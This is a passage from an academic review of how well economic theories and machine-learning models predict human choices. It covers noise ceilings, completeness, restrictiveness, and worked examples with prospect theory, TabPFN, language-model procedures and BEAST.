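|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, everyone pooled | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Networks, everyone pooled | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Logistic, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| Networks with identity | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Logistic, first games only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 11.3 |
| Networks, first games only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
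| Networks with earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

With the same inputs and no information about who was choosing, the networks barely beat the logistic model in short games and did not beat it in long ones. Most of their advantage appeared only when the person's identity was added as an input. Fitting the logistic model to each person separately helped it much less, and made it worse in short games. One likely reason is that each person supplied only about 50 training games per horizon, which is not much for estimating three parameters, whereas a network with identity as an input can still learn from everybody's games. A fairer comparison would use a hierarchical logistic model, which pulls each person's parameters towards the group average. Without it, we can't tell how much of the networks' 2.2-point lead in long games comes from a more flexible functional form and how much from better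 estimation.

Accuracy also ignores how close a model's probabilities are to the true ones, as long as they favor the same option. If people choose A 90% of the time in half of all problems and 60% in the other half, a model that always gives A a 75% chance is as accurate as one with the exact probabilities, but its log-loss is higher (0.562 instead of 0.499). The pooled networks may therefore have improved on the logistic model's probabilities in ways that accuracy does not measure. Luo and colleagues do not report the pooled log-losses that would show whether they did.

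The gap between horizons is the more important result. It was 8 points for the pooled networks and 6 points for networks given each person's identity, almost the same as for logistic models fitted to each person. If the extra variability in long games were structure that the networks could learn from these inputs, the gap should have shrunk towards zero.

The other two checks are weaker. Using only first games rules out learning from one game to the next, but it leaves roughly 140 test games in total. Here the networks predicted choices less accurately than the logistic model in both short and long games. Their gap between the two was narrower only because their shortfall was larger in short games, so it doesn't support Luo and colleagues' suggestion that the networks recovered structure in long-horizon choices.

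The networks given information from earlier games did worse than those without it. Extra inputs cannot lower the best achievable accuracy, so these networks were not fully using their data. They also received only the dictated plays from earlier games, not the free choices, so they could not have detected a habit such as returning to the side the person chose last time.

Within long games, choices became more predictable as fewer choices remained, which fits with people using randomness to explore. But people had also seen more payouts by then, which could have made the difference between the machines clearer and the choices easier to predict. Despite the paper's title, Luo and colleagues concede that the remaining gap "does not by itself establish irreducible stochasticity".

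### Networks that adapt to the person

Leaving out identity does not always make a comparison fair. Recurrent networks process trials in order and keep a summary of earlier ones, which can contain information about what kind of person is choosing. Katahira (2025) demonstrated this in *Excessive Flexibility?* with 100 simulated people who chose repeatedly between two options. After each choice, the value of the chosen option moved a fraction of the way towards the reward. This fraction is called the learning rate, and the value of the other option decayed at the same rate. Half of the people had a learning rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.9.

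Katahira fitted this learning model with one learning rate for everyone, and also trained a single recurrent network on everyone's data. In the examples shown, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the learning model's predictions and the true probabilities was about 0.05 per trial. The network's divergence was less than 0.01, after a poor start of about 20 trials. The learning model has the right form and only the shared learning rate is wrong, but a researcher might conclude from this gap that the form is wrong. When everyone had the same learning rate, both models matched the true probabilities almost perfectly.

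The remedy is to fit the simple model to each person as well, if each person provides enough data. In many of Katahira's simulations, the individually fitted models predicted better than the network. This problem does not affect Luo and colleagues' pooled comparison, because the experimenters dictated all the choices those networks received as inputs.

### Noisy people and people the model doesn't fit

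A theory often predicts some people worse than others, either because they choose more randomly or because they follow a different process. In *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024) tried to tell these explanations apart for each individual. They used a two-step task in which people first choose between two options. Each option leads to its own second stage 70% of the time and to the other option's second stage 30% of the time. People then choose again, for a reward whose probability drifts over time.

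Ger and colleagues simulated 300 agents in three equal groups. One group combined planning with simple learning from rewards, another repeated past actions out of habit, and the third chose at random with a preference for one hand. The researchers then imagined a laboratory that knew only one of these models and had to identify the agents that did not follow it. The laboratory would compare its model with a recurrent network on held-out choices and suspect a different process if the network predicted them better. This rule classified 86% of agents correctly, compared with 70% when a logistic regression on past trials replaced the network.

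They also proposed a second measure of noise: the number of epochs (passes through the training data) after which the network best predicts held-out choices. Training beyond this point makes those predictions worse because the network starts to fit chance patterns in the training data. Noisier choices contain less to learn, so the best point should come sooner. Among the simulated agents, the correlation between true noise and the best number of epochs was between −0.62 and −0.74, depending on the group. The measure is useful, but it gives only a rough estimate of how noisy any one person's choices are.

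Ger and colleagues applied both measures to 54 people aged 14 to 24, who had done the task three times over about 18 months. The standard theory, a version of the model that combines planning and reward learning, predicted the choices of people with lower IQ scores somewhat less well (r = 0.28). The network predicted better than the theory overall, so the theory misses something. But the network's advantage did not vary detectably with IQ, and the best number of training epochs averaged 227 in the lower-IQ half and 333 in the upper half. Ger and colleagues provisionally concluded that the theory predicted people with lower scores less well because they chose more noisily, not because it suited them less.

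Reviewers of Ger and colleagues' paper raised several objections. Two of the three simulated groups behaved so unlike people that ordinary plots of the data would have revealed the difference. The method also relied on first training the network on data from more than 500 other people, far more than most studies recruit. The best number of training epochs depends on traits other than noise, including a person's learning rate, although Ger and colleagues found that noise had the strongest association.

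The most serious objection is that someone might follow a precise rule that the network cannot learn, such as one that depends on events many trials back. The network would then predict this person no better than the theory does, and its training might also peak early. Someone who changed strategy between sessions would cause a similar problem. Because both measures can fail for the same reason, their agreement is weaker evidence of random choice than it seems.

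### Asking the same question twice

Repeated choices offer a way to measure noise without relying on a network to find the structure. If someone faces the same problem twice and picks A with probability p each time, independently, the two choices differ with probability

d = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose a person picks A half the time overall. If every choice is a coin flip, the two choices will differ in half of the repeated pairs. If instead some feature of the problem makes the probability of picking A 0.9 in half of the problems and 0.1 in the rest, they will differ in only 18% of pairs. The repeats therefore reveal structure even if nobody knows which feature matters.

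The average disagreement rate also limits how well any model can predict this person from the problem alone. This limit is known as a noise ceiling. If the rate is d, the lowest achievable mean squared error is d/2, and the best achievable accuracy lies between 1 − d and (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2. With 18% disagreement, the error is at least 0.09. The best accuracy is 90% if all problems are equally noisy, and 82% if the person always makes the same choice in some problems and chooses either option with equal probability in the others.

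Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, repeated games within the Horizon Task. Participants saw the same four dictated plays, with the same payouts, in two games several minutes apart. The 65 students in the main analysis played about 65 such pairs each. They chose differently in the two games less often than purely random noise would imply, but the rate was still well above zero.

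Wang and Wilson measured the two components by splitting the noise in the standard model into a part that stays the same when a game is repeated and a part that takes a new value each time. The repeating part captures any response to the game that the model's formula leaves out. As a check, they removed the information bonus from the model. The estimate for the repeating part rose, and the estimate for the other part stayed the same.

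The repeating part accounted for 14% of the noise variance (95% interval: 5% to 29%). This estimate is probably too low, because in simulations the method underestimated the standard deviation of the repeating part by about a third. A rough correction would raise the share to about a quarter. Even then, most of the noise is not a fixed response to the game, which helps explain why Luo and colleagues' pooled networks, whose only input was the current game, improved so little on the logistic model.

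Both kinds of noise were larger in long games, by about the same proportion. Wang and Wilson point out that this would happen if people simply gave less weight to the payouts so far. Halving the weight on payouts has the same effect on choices as doubling everything else in the formula, including both kinds of noise. The apparent increase in randomness may therefore come from people responding less to reward.

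### What counts as the same choice

A noise ceiling depends on what the researcher holds fixed. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), on models of brain recordings, counts everything predictable from the attributes fixed within a trial as reproducible. The ceiling would be lower if only signals shared by most people counted. The same applies to choices. For the two equal groups with opposite attitudes to risk, the ceiling is 100% for a model that includes identity and 50% for one that doesn't.

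The time between repeats also affects how often they disagree. In the example of the tired chooser, 18% of pairs disagree if both choices fall on the same day and the person's state does not change. If the repeats are weeks apart, so that the person's state at one is unrelated to their state at the other, half of the pairs disagree. If the repeats are too close together, people may also remember their first answer and stick to it.

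Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat noise as structure. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) considers experiments that measure the same preference in two ways, by direct choice and by asking for valuations. Under its basic assumptions, a person with stable preferences can favour the safe option with different probabilities under the two methods, but the probabilities must be both above one half or both below it.

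Group averages need not obey this rule. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safe option and favour it with probability 0.9 in choices and 0.6 in valuations, while the other 40% favour it with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The group then favours the safe option 66% of the time in choices and 40% in valuations. The group's preference appears to reverse, though nobody's preference has changed. The paper therefore proposes testing whether stable preferences could produce a given pair of averages, instead of testing whether the two averages are equal.

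### Unmeasured causes

Networks and repeated choices can show only that the remaining variability is unpredictable from the measured inputs, not that it is truly random. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who avoids a favourite restaurant after seeing an ex go in. The decision has a clear cause, but it looks random in data that do not record the ex. In their experiment, the cause might be where people looked or whether they were fidgeting. The 86% of noise variance that did not repeat is therefore an upper limit on true randomness, which could in principle be zero. Luo and colleagues suggest recording eye movements, video, pupil size and heart rate to see how much of the remaining variability these can predict.

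For forecasting, it often doesn't matter whether the noise is truly random, as long as the unmeasured causes are as common in the new setting as in the old one. If the tired chooser starts sleeping properly, for example, the probability of picking A rises from 50% to 90%, but a model that had treated the variation as noise would still predict 50%.

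## Measuring how much a model explains and how much it rules out

A model's prediction error is hard to judge on its own when the measured inputs leave some behaviour unpredictable. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that being right 55% of the time would be a striking success for the direction of a share price but a very poor result for the movement of the Earth. They therefore compare a model's error with what is achievable. Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that a model attains:

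completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is a simple rule that any sensible model should beat, such as pricing every lottery at its expected value. Suppose the baseline has a squared error of 100, the model has 70, and the best possible rule with the same inputs has 60. The model reduces the error by 30 out of a possible 40, so it is 75% complete. If the baseline were the average response, the model would explain 30% of the variance, but that figure alone does not show whether the most any model could explain with those inputs is 40% or 100%.

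A theory can leave most of the squared error in place and still be nearly complete. Prospect theory is 95% complete on the 25 lotteries from Bruhin and colleagues' experiment, although its squared error there is still about 65% of the expected-value rule's. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues got a very different result when they tried to predict the errors people make in imitating random coin flips. The best model they used was only 24% complete, so a better model of the same inputs could improve predictions a great deal. (An older measure, the equivalent number of observations, is the number of earlier responses whose average would predict as well as the theory.)

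Completeness normally uses the parameters that fit the data best. Two theories with the same formula therefore get the same score, even if only one specifies which parameter values are likely. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* proposes a probabilistic version, which averages the error over a theory's distribution of parameter values. The probabilistic score can never exceed the fitted score, because no distribution of parameter values can have a lower average error than the best single value. For prospect theory, the gap between the two scores is the drop that occurred when its parameters came from earlier studies.

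### Baselines and benchmarks

Researchers have to estimate the best achievable error because they can't observe it. A lookup table works well for this if the data contain many responses to each problem. In the Bruhin data, 179 people priced the lotteries, so in tenfold cross-validation each table entry is the mean of about 161 responses. Sampling noise then raises the table's error by only about 0.6%. With five responses per entry, it would raise the error by 20%. Prospect theory's error is only 3% above that of the actual table, so it would predict better than the five-response table and appear to be more than 100% complete.

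Most data from outside the laboratory have few repeated problems, so researchers use a flexible learner as the benchmark. Its error is only an upper estimate of the lowest achievable error, since another learner might do better. A weak benchmark inflates completeness. In the round-number example, the model's score rises from 75% to 86% if the best learner tried has an error of 65, and to 100% if that error is 70. A weak baseline also inflates completeness. A naive error of 200 instead of 100 would raise the model's original score from 75% to 93%. Completeness figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the baselines and benchmarks are similar.

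The scores also depend on the problems in the experiment. A theory that works well for small stakes and badly for large ones will look more complete if the experimenter mostly offers small stakes.

### Where theories are nearly complete

Liang surveys comparisons of economic models with lookup tables or machine learning. The table lists her examples and adds the coin-flip result. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

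| What researchers predicted | How the economic models did |
|---|---|
| Certainty equivalents of lotteries with two or three outcomes | Nearly complete |
| Choices between risky options with two or three equally likely states | Nearly complete |
| Average cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas | Nearly complete |
| Certainty equivalents of lotteries with unknown probabilities | Well short |
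| How people play a game the first time they see it | Well short |
| Repeated play of a game in which the equilibrium is to randomise | About 30% complete in one study |
| People's attempts to imitate coin flips | 24% complete |
| Choices between widely varied pairs of lotteries | Well short |

Liang considers it an open question whether anything systematic separates the two groups. Theories may do well when the problems differ in only a few ways. Three numbers describe a two-outcome lottery, which limits the patterns that a three-parameter formula could miss. A pair of lotteries with several outcomes each takes many more numbers to describe.

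Choices between lotteries are not beyond the reach of simple models, though. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that people choose more randomly when a comparison involves large tradeoffs. In their model, the ease of comparing options x and y increases with

|v_x − v_y| / d(x, y)

where v is an option's value and d measures how different the options' features are. A phone plan at 11 dollars a month and 3.45 dollars per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at 10.95 and 4.45, because the monthly fees are almost equal. A plan at 32 dollars a month and 1.60 per gigabyte is harder to compare with either. Across repeats of the same problem, people were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently at the highest level of tradeoff complexity than at the lowest.

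Shubatt and Yang report that their model captures over 90% of the predictable variation in choices between lotteries and between payments at different dates, and 70% in choices between goods with several attributes. It improves the predictive power of leading models of lottery and intertemporal choice by 10% to 22%. This suggests that part of what those models missed was variation in noise from one problem to the next, which a logit with a single noise scale cannot represent. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in Liang's survey, which uses different datasets and benchmarks.

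### Selten's measure

A theory may be nearly complete because it captures the right pattern, or because it could have fitted almost any pattern. Machine-learning methods usually score high on completeness for the second reason. To tell which reason applies, researchers need to know how well the theory would have fitted the data if people had behaved differently.

In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed measuring the share of all possible datasets that a model can fit exactly. A model that fits every dataset rules out nothing, so a good fit is uninformative. The measure is intuitive but hard to apply. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* notes that researchers often don't know which datasets a formula can fit exactly, and that mathematicians have not worked this out for the popular three-parameter version of prospect theory.

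Exact fit is also too strict a criterion for numerical answers. Prospect theory has only three parameters, so the share of possible price lists for 25 lotteries that it fits exactly is zero. The share for expected utility is also zero, even though prospect theory comes close to many more price lists than expected utility does.

Liang gives an example of another weakness of Selten's measure, restated here in terms of insurance. Suppose researchers record the share of people who buy insurance when the risk is low and when it is high. Model A allows any pair of shares in which more people buy at high risk. Model B divides the square of possible pairs into a 10-by-10 chequerboard and allows only the pairs in black cells. Each model allows half of all pairs, so they are equally restrictive by Selten's measure. But Model A expresses a real regularity, while every possible pair is close to one that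 Model B allows.

### Restrictiveness

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang replaced exact fit with approximate fit. Their measure, restrictiveness, takes five steps:

1. Choose the problems and a naive baseline.
2. State the background conditions that behaviour must meet to be eligible, for example that a lottery with a bigger prize is never worth less.
3. Draw many complete sets of answers at random from those that meet the conditions.
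4. Fit the model to each set as closely as possible, and record its error and the baseline's.
5. Divide the model's average error by the baseline's average error.

If the baseline is a special case of the model, the result lies between zero and one. A result of zero means the model can fit any eligible behaviour, and a result of one means it fits no better than the baseline. In the insurance example, where the baseline always predicts a share of one half, Model A scores 0.25 and Model B about 0.002.

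The next table shows the steps for expected utility with power utility and two lotteries, a 10% chance and a 90% chance of 100 dollars. The baseline is expected value, under which they are worth 10 and 90 dollars. Real applications use many more draws and problems.

| Simulated prices (10% chance, 90% chance) | Best-fitting α | Squared error, expected utility | Squared error, expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
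| 2 and 80 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 82.0 |
| 40 and 95 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 462.5 |
| 20 and 70 | 0.30 | 199.2 | 250.0 |
| Average | | 66.8 | 264.8 |

Restrictiveness is 66.8/264.8 = 0.25. Almost all of expected utility's error comes from the third row, the prospect-theory pattern that no single α can match. The 2020 version of the measure averaged the three ratios instead, which would give 0.27.

One minus a model's restrictiveness is its average completeness on simulated behaviour, with more weight on the cases where the baseline does badly. This follows if we treat the simulated answers as noise-free data, because the best achievable error is then zero and completeness is one minus the model's error divided by the baseline's. Liang reports that prospect theory's restrictiveness for two-outcome lotteries is 0.28, so the theory would be about 72% complete on random eligible data, compared with about 95%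 on the real data. That comparison makes the 95% much less impressive than it looks in isolation. Liang adds that the theory becomes more restrictive when lotteries have more outcomes, so a good fit to those lotteries would be stronger evidence for it.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how restrictive a model is. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* compares models of how people play 466 games for the first time, where each player has three possible actions. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, which assumes that people differ in how many steps of strategic reasoning they take, fits most simulated behaviour badly and real behaviour much better. This suggests that it captures something specific about people. Another model with the same number of parameters assumes that everyone responds, with some noise, as if their opponent chose at random. It fits real play better and is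 also more restrictive.

Cross-validation and other standard guards against overfitting tend to favour more flexible models as data accumulate, because a large dataset can support more parameters. Restrictiveness doesn't depend on the observed data, so collecting more data doesn't make a flexible model more restrictive.

### Prospect theory and AI systems on the same scale

Fudenberg, Gao and You extend restrictiveness from formulas to any procedure that takes in data and returns a prediction rule, such as a neural network or a language model that reads a table and writes a program. Researchers can't list every rule a language model might produce, but they can give it simulated data and see how well its program predicts.

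In the lottery application, the prizes and the probability vary continuously over the ranges in the Bruhin experiment. An eligible pricing rule must set each lottery's price between its two prizes, and must not lower the price when either prize or the chance of the larger one rises. Fudenberg, Gao and You drew 100 random pricing rules from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, which they adjusted to meet these conditions. For each rule, every procedure received the noise-free prices of n lotteries and predicted the prices of 1,000 others. The baseline was expected value. The researchers then measured completeness on 4,459 prices from the 179 real participants.

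The benchmark for completeness was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many synthetic tables. It takes a new table as input and makes predictions without further training. Both language-model procedures used Claude Sonnet 5.5. The single completion is the low-effort setup described earlier, in which the model wrote its program without running any code. The agent worked at high effort and could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds before answering. The table shows results for n = 100.

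| Procedure | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory with α, γ and δ | 0.123 | 0.976 |
| Prospect theory with α and γ | 0.584 | 0.976 |
| Prospect theory with γ and δ | 0.148 | 0.951 |
| Prospect theory with γ only | 0.737 | 0.685 |
| Prospect theory with α and δ | 0.253 | 0.266 |
| Expected utility (α only) | 0.852 | 0.249 |
| TabPFN | 0.014 | 1 (benchmark) |
| Language model, single completion | 0.328 | 0.988 |
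| Language model, agent | 0.025 | 0.989 |

Three-parameter prospect theory's score of 0.123 means it would be about 88% complete on simulated behaviour, only ten percentage points less than on real behaviour. The version without δ would be 42% complete on simulated behaviour but is 98% complete on real behaviour, so its success is much stronger evidence that people price lotteries in the way the formula describes. These data give little reason to keep δ, because dropping it does not measurably reduce predictive accuracy.

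The two-parameter version sets δ = 1, so the decision weight on a 50% chance is one half whatever the value of γ. Fudenberg, Gao and You also kept α at or below 1, so the utility function can't make anyone risk-seeking. The model therefore can't fit simulated people who pay more than the expected value for an even chance. Its restrictiveness comes from the limits on its parameters as well as from its formula. The limit on α is also part of the reason expected utility scores 0.852 here, whereas in the two-lottery example α could exceed 1.

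TabPFN's score of 0.014 means it can learn almost any eligible pricing rule from 100 examples. Its accurate predictions for real people are useful for forecasting but reveal almost nothing about how people choose, because the model would have predicted nearly any other behaviour just as well.

The single completion's score of 0.328 is harder to interpret, because a procedure can score high either by favouring certain kinds of rule or by learning badly. The completion did favour one kind, using a rank-dependent formula in 92% of the simulated tasks, compared with only 10% for the agent. Rank-dependent formulas combine a utility function with probability weighting, and they include prospect theory. But the completion's score also rose from 0.167 with 50 lotteries to 0.389 with 200, while three-parameter prospect theory's stayed at about 0.12. More data should not make a theory's restrictions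 tighter. A large part of the completion's restrictiveness came from not using the data it had. In 28 of the 100 tasks at n = 100, its program used fixed coefficients instead of estimating them from the data, and these programs scored 0.659, compared with 0.206 for the other 72.

The prompt's wording also affected the completion's score, which fell to 0.138 when the prompt gave the model the role of a data scientist and told it to train a machine-learning method. Completeness on the real data stayed between 0.985 and 0.994 for both procedures under all five prompts that Fudenberg, Gao and You tried, so predictive accuracy alone would not have revealed any of these differences.

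The agent's 0.025 means that it could have fitted almost anything, but on the real prices it chose a rank-dependent formula with few parameters in all ten rounds of cross-validation. It rarely chose such formulas for simulated data, so this is evidence for the theory. The evidence is only mild because the Bruhin data are public, and Fudenberg, Gao and You warn that the language models may have seen them in training.

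In the table, prospect theory with γ alone is both more complete and more restrictive than the version with α and δ, so choosing between them is easy. Choosing between γ alone and the version with α and γ is harder, because adding α raises completeness by 0.29 but lowers restrictiveness by 0.15, and there is no accepted way to weigh one against the other. Liang observes that if researchers already knew the true rule, a model containing only that rule would be perfect on both measures. They accept flexibility because they are unsure of the truth, or because they want one model to cover populations that differ. She calls a precise theory of this tradeoff an open problem, and treats transfer error, the error in predicting a domain that supplied no training data, as a third dimension.

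### Choosing the behaviour to simulate

Restrictiveness depends on the eligible set and on the evaluation distribution, which determines how often each kind of eligible behaviour is drawn. If the eligible set contained only behaviour that prospect theory can produce, the theory's restrictiveness would be zero. If the set included people who pay less when the chance of winning rises, the theory would look more restrictive, but only because it rules out behaviour that nobody expected. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* compares choosing the set and distribution to choosing the alternatives against which to calculate a statistical test's power. Prior knowledge guides the choice, and no formula gives the right answer.

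The scores depend on the design. Three-parameter prospect theory scores 0.28 in the earlier work, which used a fixed list of lotteries and drew prices differently, and 0.123 with the smooth pricing rules. A flexible formula can probably fit smooth rules more easily than jagged ones. In the 2020 paper, the version with γ and δ was substantially more restrictive than the full theory, but in the new design the difference is only 0.025.

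Fudenberg, Gao and You therefore checked whether their rankings would hold under other choices. In one exercise, they let the weight on each simulated rule range from a third to three times its original value, and looked for the weights least favourable to each conclusion. The single completion remained more restrictive than full prospect theory, which remained more restrictive than the agent. The parameters γ and δ each still added more flexibility than α, but which of the two added more could change once the weights varied by a factor of more than about 2.4.

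They also drew pricing rules from a different source, the synthetic data used to train TabICL, a competitor of TabPFN. The score for full prospect theory rose from 0.123 to 0.126, and the agent's stayed at 0.025. The two-parameter version fell from 0.584 to 0.498, and the completion from 0.328 to 0.266. Across 14 procedures, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.978, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the individual scores. But these checks do not cover a different view of which pricing rules are eligible, because both designs imposed the same two background conditions and reweighting cannot add behaviour that the original simulation never produced.

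Researchers also have to choose how to measure error. In a separate application to consumer demand, Fudenberg, Gao and You use one score for errors in market shares and another for errors in price responses, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Random labels and Rademacher complexity

One extreme choice is to simulate pure noise. Computer scientists do this when they calculate Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a set of prediction rules is. They label each of n problems +1 or −1 by coin flip, and find the rule in the model that best matches the labels:

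R_n = E[ max_θ (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f_θ(x_i) ]

Here σ_i is the random label, f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction between −1 and 1, and E is the average over labels and problems. A model that can match every pattern of labels scores 1. A model containing only "always choose A" and "always choose B" scores about 0.25 with ten problems and 0.08 with 100, because it can only match whichever label comes up more often.

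Ellis and Neff (2026) show in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* that this is closely related to restrictiveness. If the eligible behaviour is all patterns of random labels, and the error is one minus the average product of prediction and label, then the model's average error in a sample is 1 − R_n. Any fixed baseline has an average error of one on random labels, so the sample version of restrictiveness is also 1 − R_n.

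Random labels become useless for comparing many theories as the number of choice problems, n, grows. If a model of yes-or-no choices rules out at least one pattern of answers for every large enough set of problems, its Rademacher complexity tends to zero. Ellis and Neff use the example of expected utility and Choquet expected utility, an extension that allows people to avoid gambles with unknown odds. The extension permits strictly more behaviour, but both count as fully restrictive in the limit. An eligible set would distinguish them if it contained only behaviour that Choquet expected utility allows, including some that expected utility rules out. This is a good reason to simulate plausible people instead of using random labels.

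The advantage of Rademacher complexity is that it limits how much a model's fit in a sample can mislead. Ellis and Neff prove a similar bound for restrictiveness with more realistic eligible sets:

Gen_n ≤ D · (1 − r_n)

Gen_n is the largest amount by which any rule in the model has lower error in a sample of n problems than in the population, averaged over samples. D is based on the error of whichever extreme rule does worse, the one that always gives the lowest possible answer or the one that always gives the highest. r_n is the model's average error when fitted to simulated samples, divided by D. Intuitively, a model that fits simulated samples poorly has little scope to fit a real sample better than it fits the population. The proof requires that both the model's predictions and the eligible behaviour never fall as some input rises, such as the probability of winning. The error measure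 must also meet certain conditions, which squared error does.

In their example, a simulated person chooses between c dollars for sure and a 50% chance of 3c dollars, where c varies evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. The person takes the gamble when c is below 1 and the sure amount otherwise. The analyst's model is expected utility with power utility, which implies the same choice at every c, so it is wrong in half of all problems whatever its parameter. But a sample of 100 problems rarely has exactly as many with c below 1 as above it, so the better of the two constant rules, always gambling or always taking the sure amount, is wrong in only 46% of the sample on average. The sample therefore understates the error by an average of 4 percentage points, which is exactly what the bound allows.

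Under the same conditions, the bound also limits how much a sample can overstate completeness on average. But it applies to noise-free answers and averages over the eligible behaviour, so it cannot replace testing a model on held-out data from real people.

### The Random Rule Model

*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) applies both measures to a model that looks very different from prospect theory. The model assumes that people switch between 12 fixed rules for choosing between two lotteries. Some rules compare the worst or most likely outcomes, and others use the most salient difference or possible regret. Two more represent inattention, one by always picking the left lottery and the other by always picking the right. The rules have no parameters, but their weights depend on 12 features of the lotteries, such as the gap in expected value.

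Seror fitted the Random Rule Model to choices from 9,831 pairs of lotteries and tested how well it predicted choice rates for held-out pairs. The baseline, expected utility with a utility function learned by a neural network, had a mean squared error of 0.0222. The benchmark was the Mixture of Theories, a neural network that blends several utility and weighting functions, and its error was 0.0114. The Random Rule Model had an error of 0.0117, so it closed about 97% of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark.

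This is a good result, but the benchmark was not the best available. Seror also reports an error of 0.0096 for boosted trees, a method that adds decision trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Against that benchmark, completeness falls to about 83%. But the baseline was a trained model rather than a naive guess, which makes the score harder to achieve than most.

Much of the model's accuracy also depends on the two inattention rules. They receive 54% of the total weight, and Seror acknowledges that some of this may be absorbing prediction error instead of measuring inattention. Because their weights vary with the 12 lottery features, a model with only these two rules would be an ordinary logit in those features. Without them, the error rises to 0.0201. The ten remaining rules still predict slightly better than the neural version of expected utility, but they close only about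 19% of the gap to the Mixture of Theories, compared with 97% when the inattention rules are included.

To measure restrictiveness, Seror shuffled the observed choice rates among the lottery pairs, refitted each model to the shuffled data, and divided the model's error by that of a constant prediction. The Random Rule Model scored about 1.0, which means it fit the shuffled data about as poorly as the constant did. The Mixture of Theories scored about 0.2, so it can evidently fit much of the data even when the data are meaningless.

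However, shuffled data are close to pure noise, so this test has much the same weakness as random labels. The weights in the Random Rule Model have 143 free coefficients, and each training set contains about 8,850 pairs. A linear regression with 143 coefficients would also score about 0.98 on that many shuffled choice rates, whatever its inputs were. The score of 1.0 therefore shows that the model has few parameters for the amount of data, but not that it rules out plausible behaviour that people don't show. A more demanding test would use simulated choices that respect basic conditions, for example that a better prize never makes a lottery less popular.

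## How much data a flexible learner needs to beat a theory

The less a model rules out, the more data it needs to make good predictions. With few observations, a flexible learner often predicts worse than a theory that is only roughly right. As observations accumulate, the theory's error levels off, because more data improve the estimates of its few parameters but cannot correct its form. The flexible learner's error keeps falling and may eventually drop below the theory's.

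### A worked example

A model's excess error is its squared error above that of the best possible rule. Suppose that after training on n observations, a simple model has an excess error of 0.010 + 0.3/n and a flexible learner has one of 0.001 + 30/n. The constant terms are the error from too narrow a form, called bias. The terms that shrink with n are the error from poorly estimated parameters, called variance. In linear regression, the variance term is about kσ²/n, where k is the number of coefficients and σ² is the variance of the noise. If σ² = 0.1, the simple model would have 3 coefficients and the flexible learner would have 300.

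| Observations | Excess error, simple model | Excess error, flexible learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0130 | 0.3010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0103 | 0.0310 |
| 3,300 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0040 |
| 100,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0013 |

The two errors are equal when n = (30 − 0.3)/(0.010 − 0.001) = 3,300. With 1,000 observations, a researcher who only wants good predictions should use the simple model, even knowing that its form is wrong. The simple model's lower error at that size doesn't mean it has captured all the structure, because with 100,000 observations the flexible learner's excess error is about an eighth of the simple model's.

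The crossing point moves if the study or the models change. Each row of the next table makes one change to the original example.

| Change | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| Twice the noise variance (0.3 and 30 become 0.6 and 60) | 6,600 |
| A better theory (0.010 becomes 0.004) | 9,900 |
| More varied problems, which the theory fits worse (0.010 becomes 0.028) | 1,100 |
| Known structure built into the flexible learner (30 becomes 3) | 300 |

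More varied problems would probably make the flexible learner's task harder too, so the third row overstates their effect. If the flexible learner's constant is as high as the theory's, it never catches up. Researchers can also choose especially informative problems, which Reichman and colleagues recommend because they see scarce data as a major bottleneck in using machine learning to study decisions.

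Sample size depends on whether n counts choices or problems. The experiment behind the 2018 competition described below yielded more than 500,000 single choices, which *OptScientist* (2026) split at random into training and test sets, but those choices came from only a few hundred problems. A network learning how choices depend on prizes and probabilities therefore has only a few hundred examples to learn from, however many people answered each one. Extra answers reduce the noise in each example but add no information about problems that nobody faced.

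### How BEAST works

The theory that flexible learners have found hardest to beat on small datasets is called BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, summarise it as a rule for choosing between gambles A and B. The person chooses A if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value. ST is the gamble's average payoff in a set of imagined outcomes, and e is normally distributed noise. People imagine outcomes using several mental tools, some of which are biased. Suppose A pays 3 dollars for sure, and B pays 4 dollars with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The table shows each tool's average result.

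| Mental tool | A | B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw outcomes with their stated probabilities | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Treat all outcomes as equally likely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Assume the worst outcome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Count only whether the payoff is positive, zero or negative | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

B's expected value is 0.2 higher than A's. But if someone uses all four tools equally, the tools give A an average advantage of 1.0, so A leads by 0.8 overall. With a noise standard deviation of 1, this simplified version of the model predicts that the person chooses A, the sure 3 dollars, 79% of the time. Someone who relied mainly on the first tool would usually choose B, because B pays more than A in 80% of the imagined draws. This tool makes people tend to avoid the option they would probably regret.

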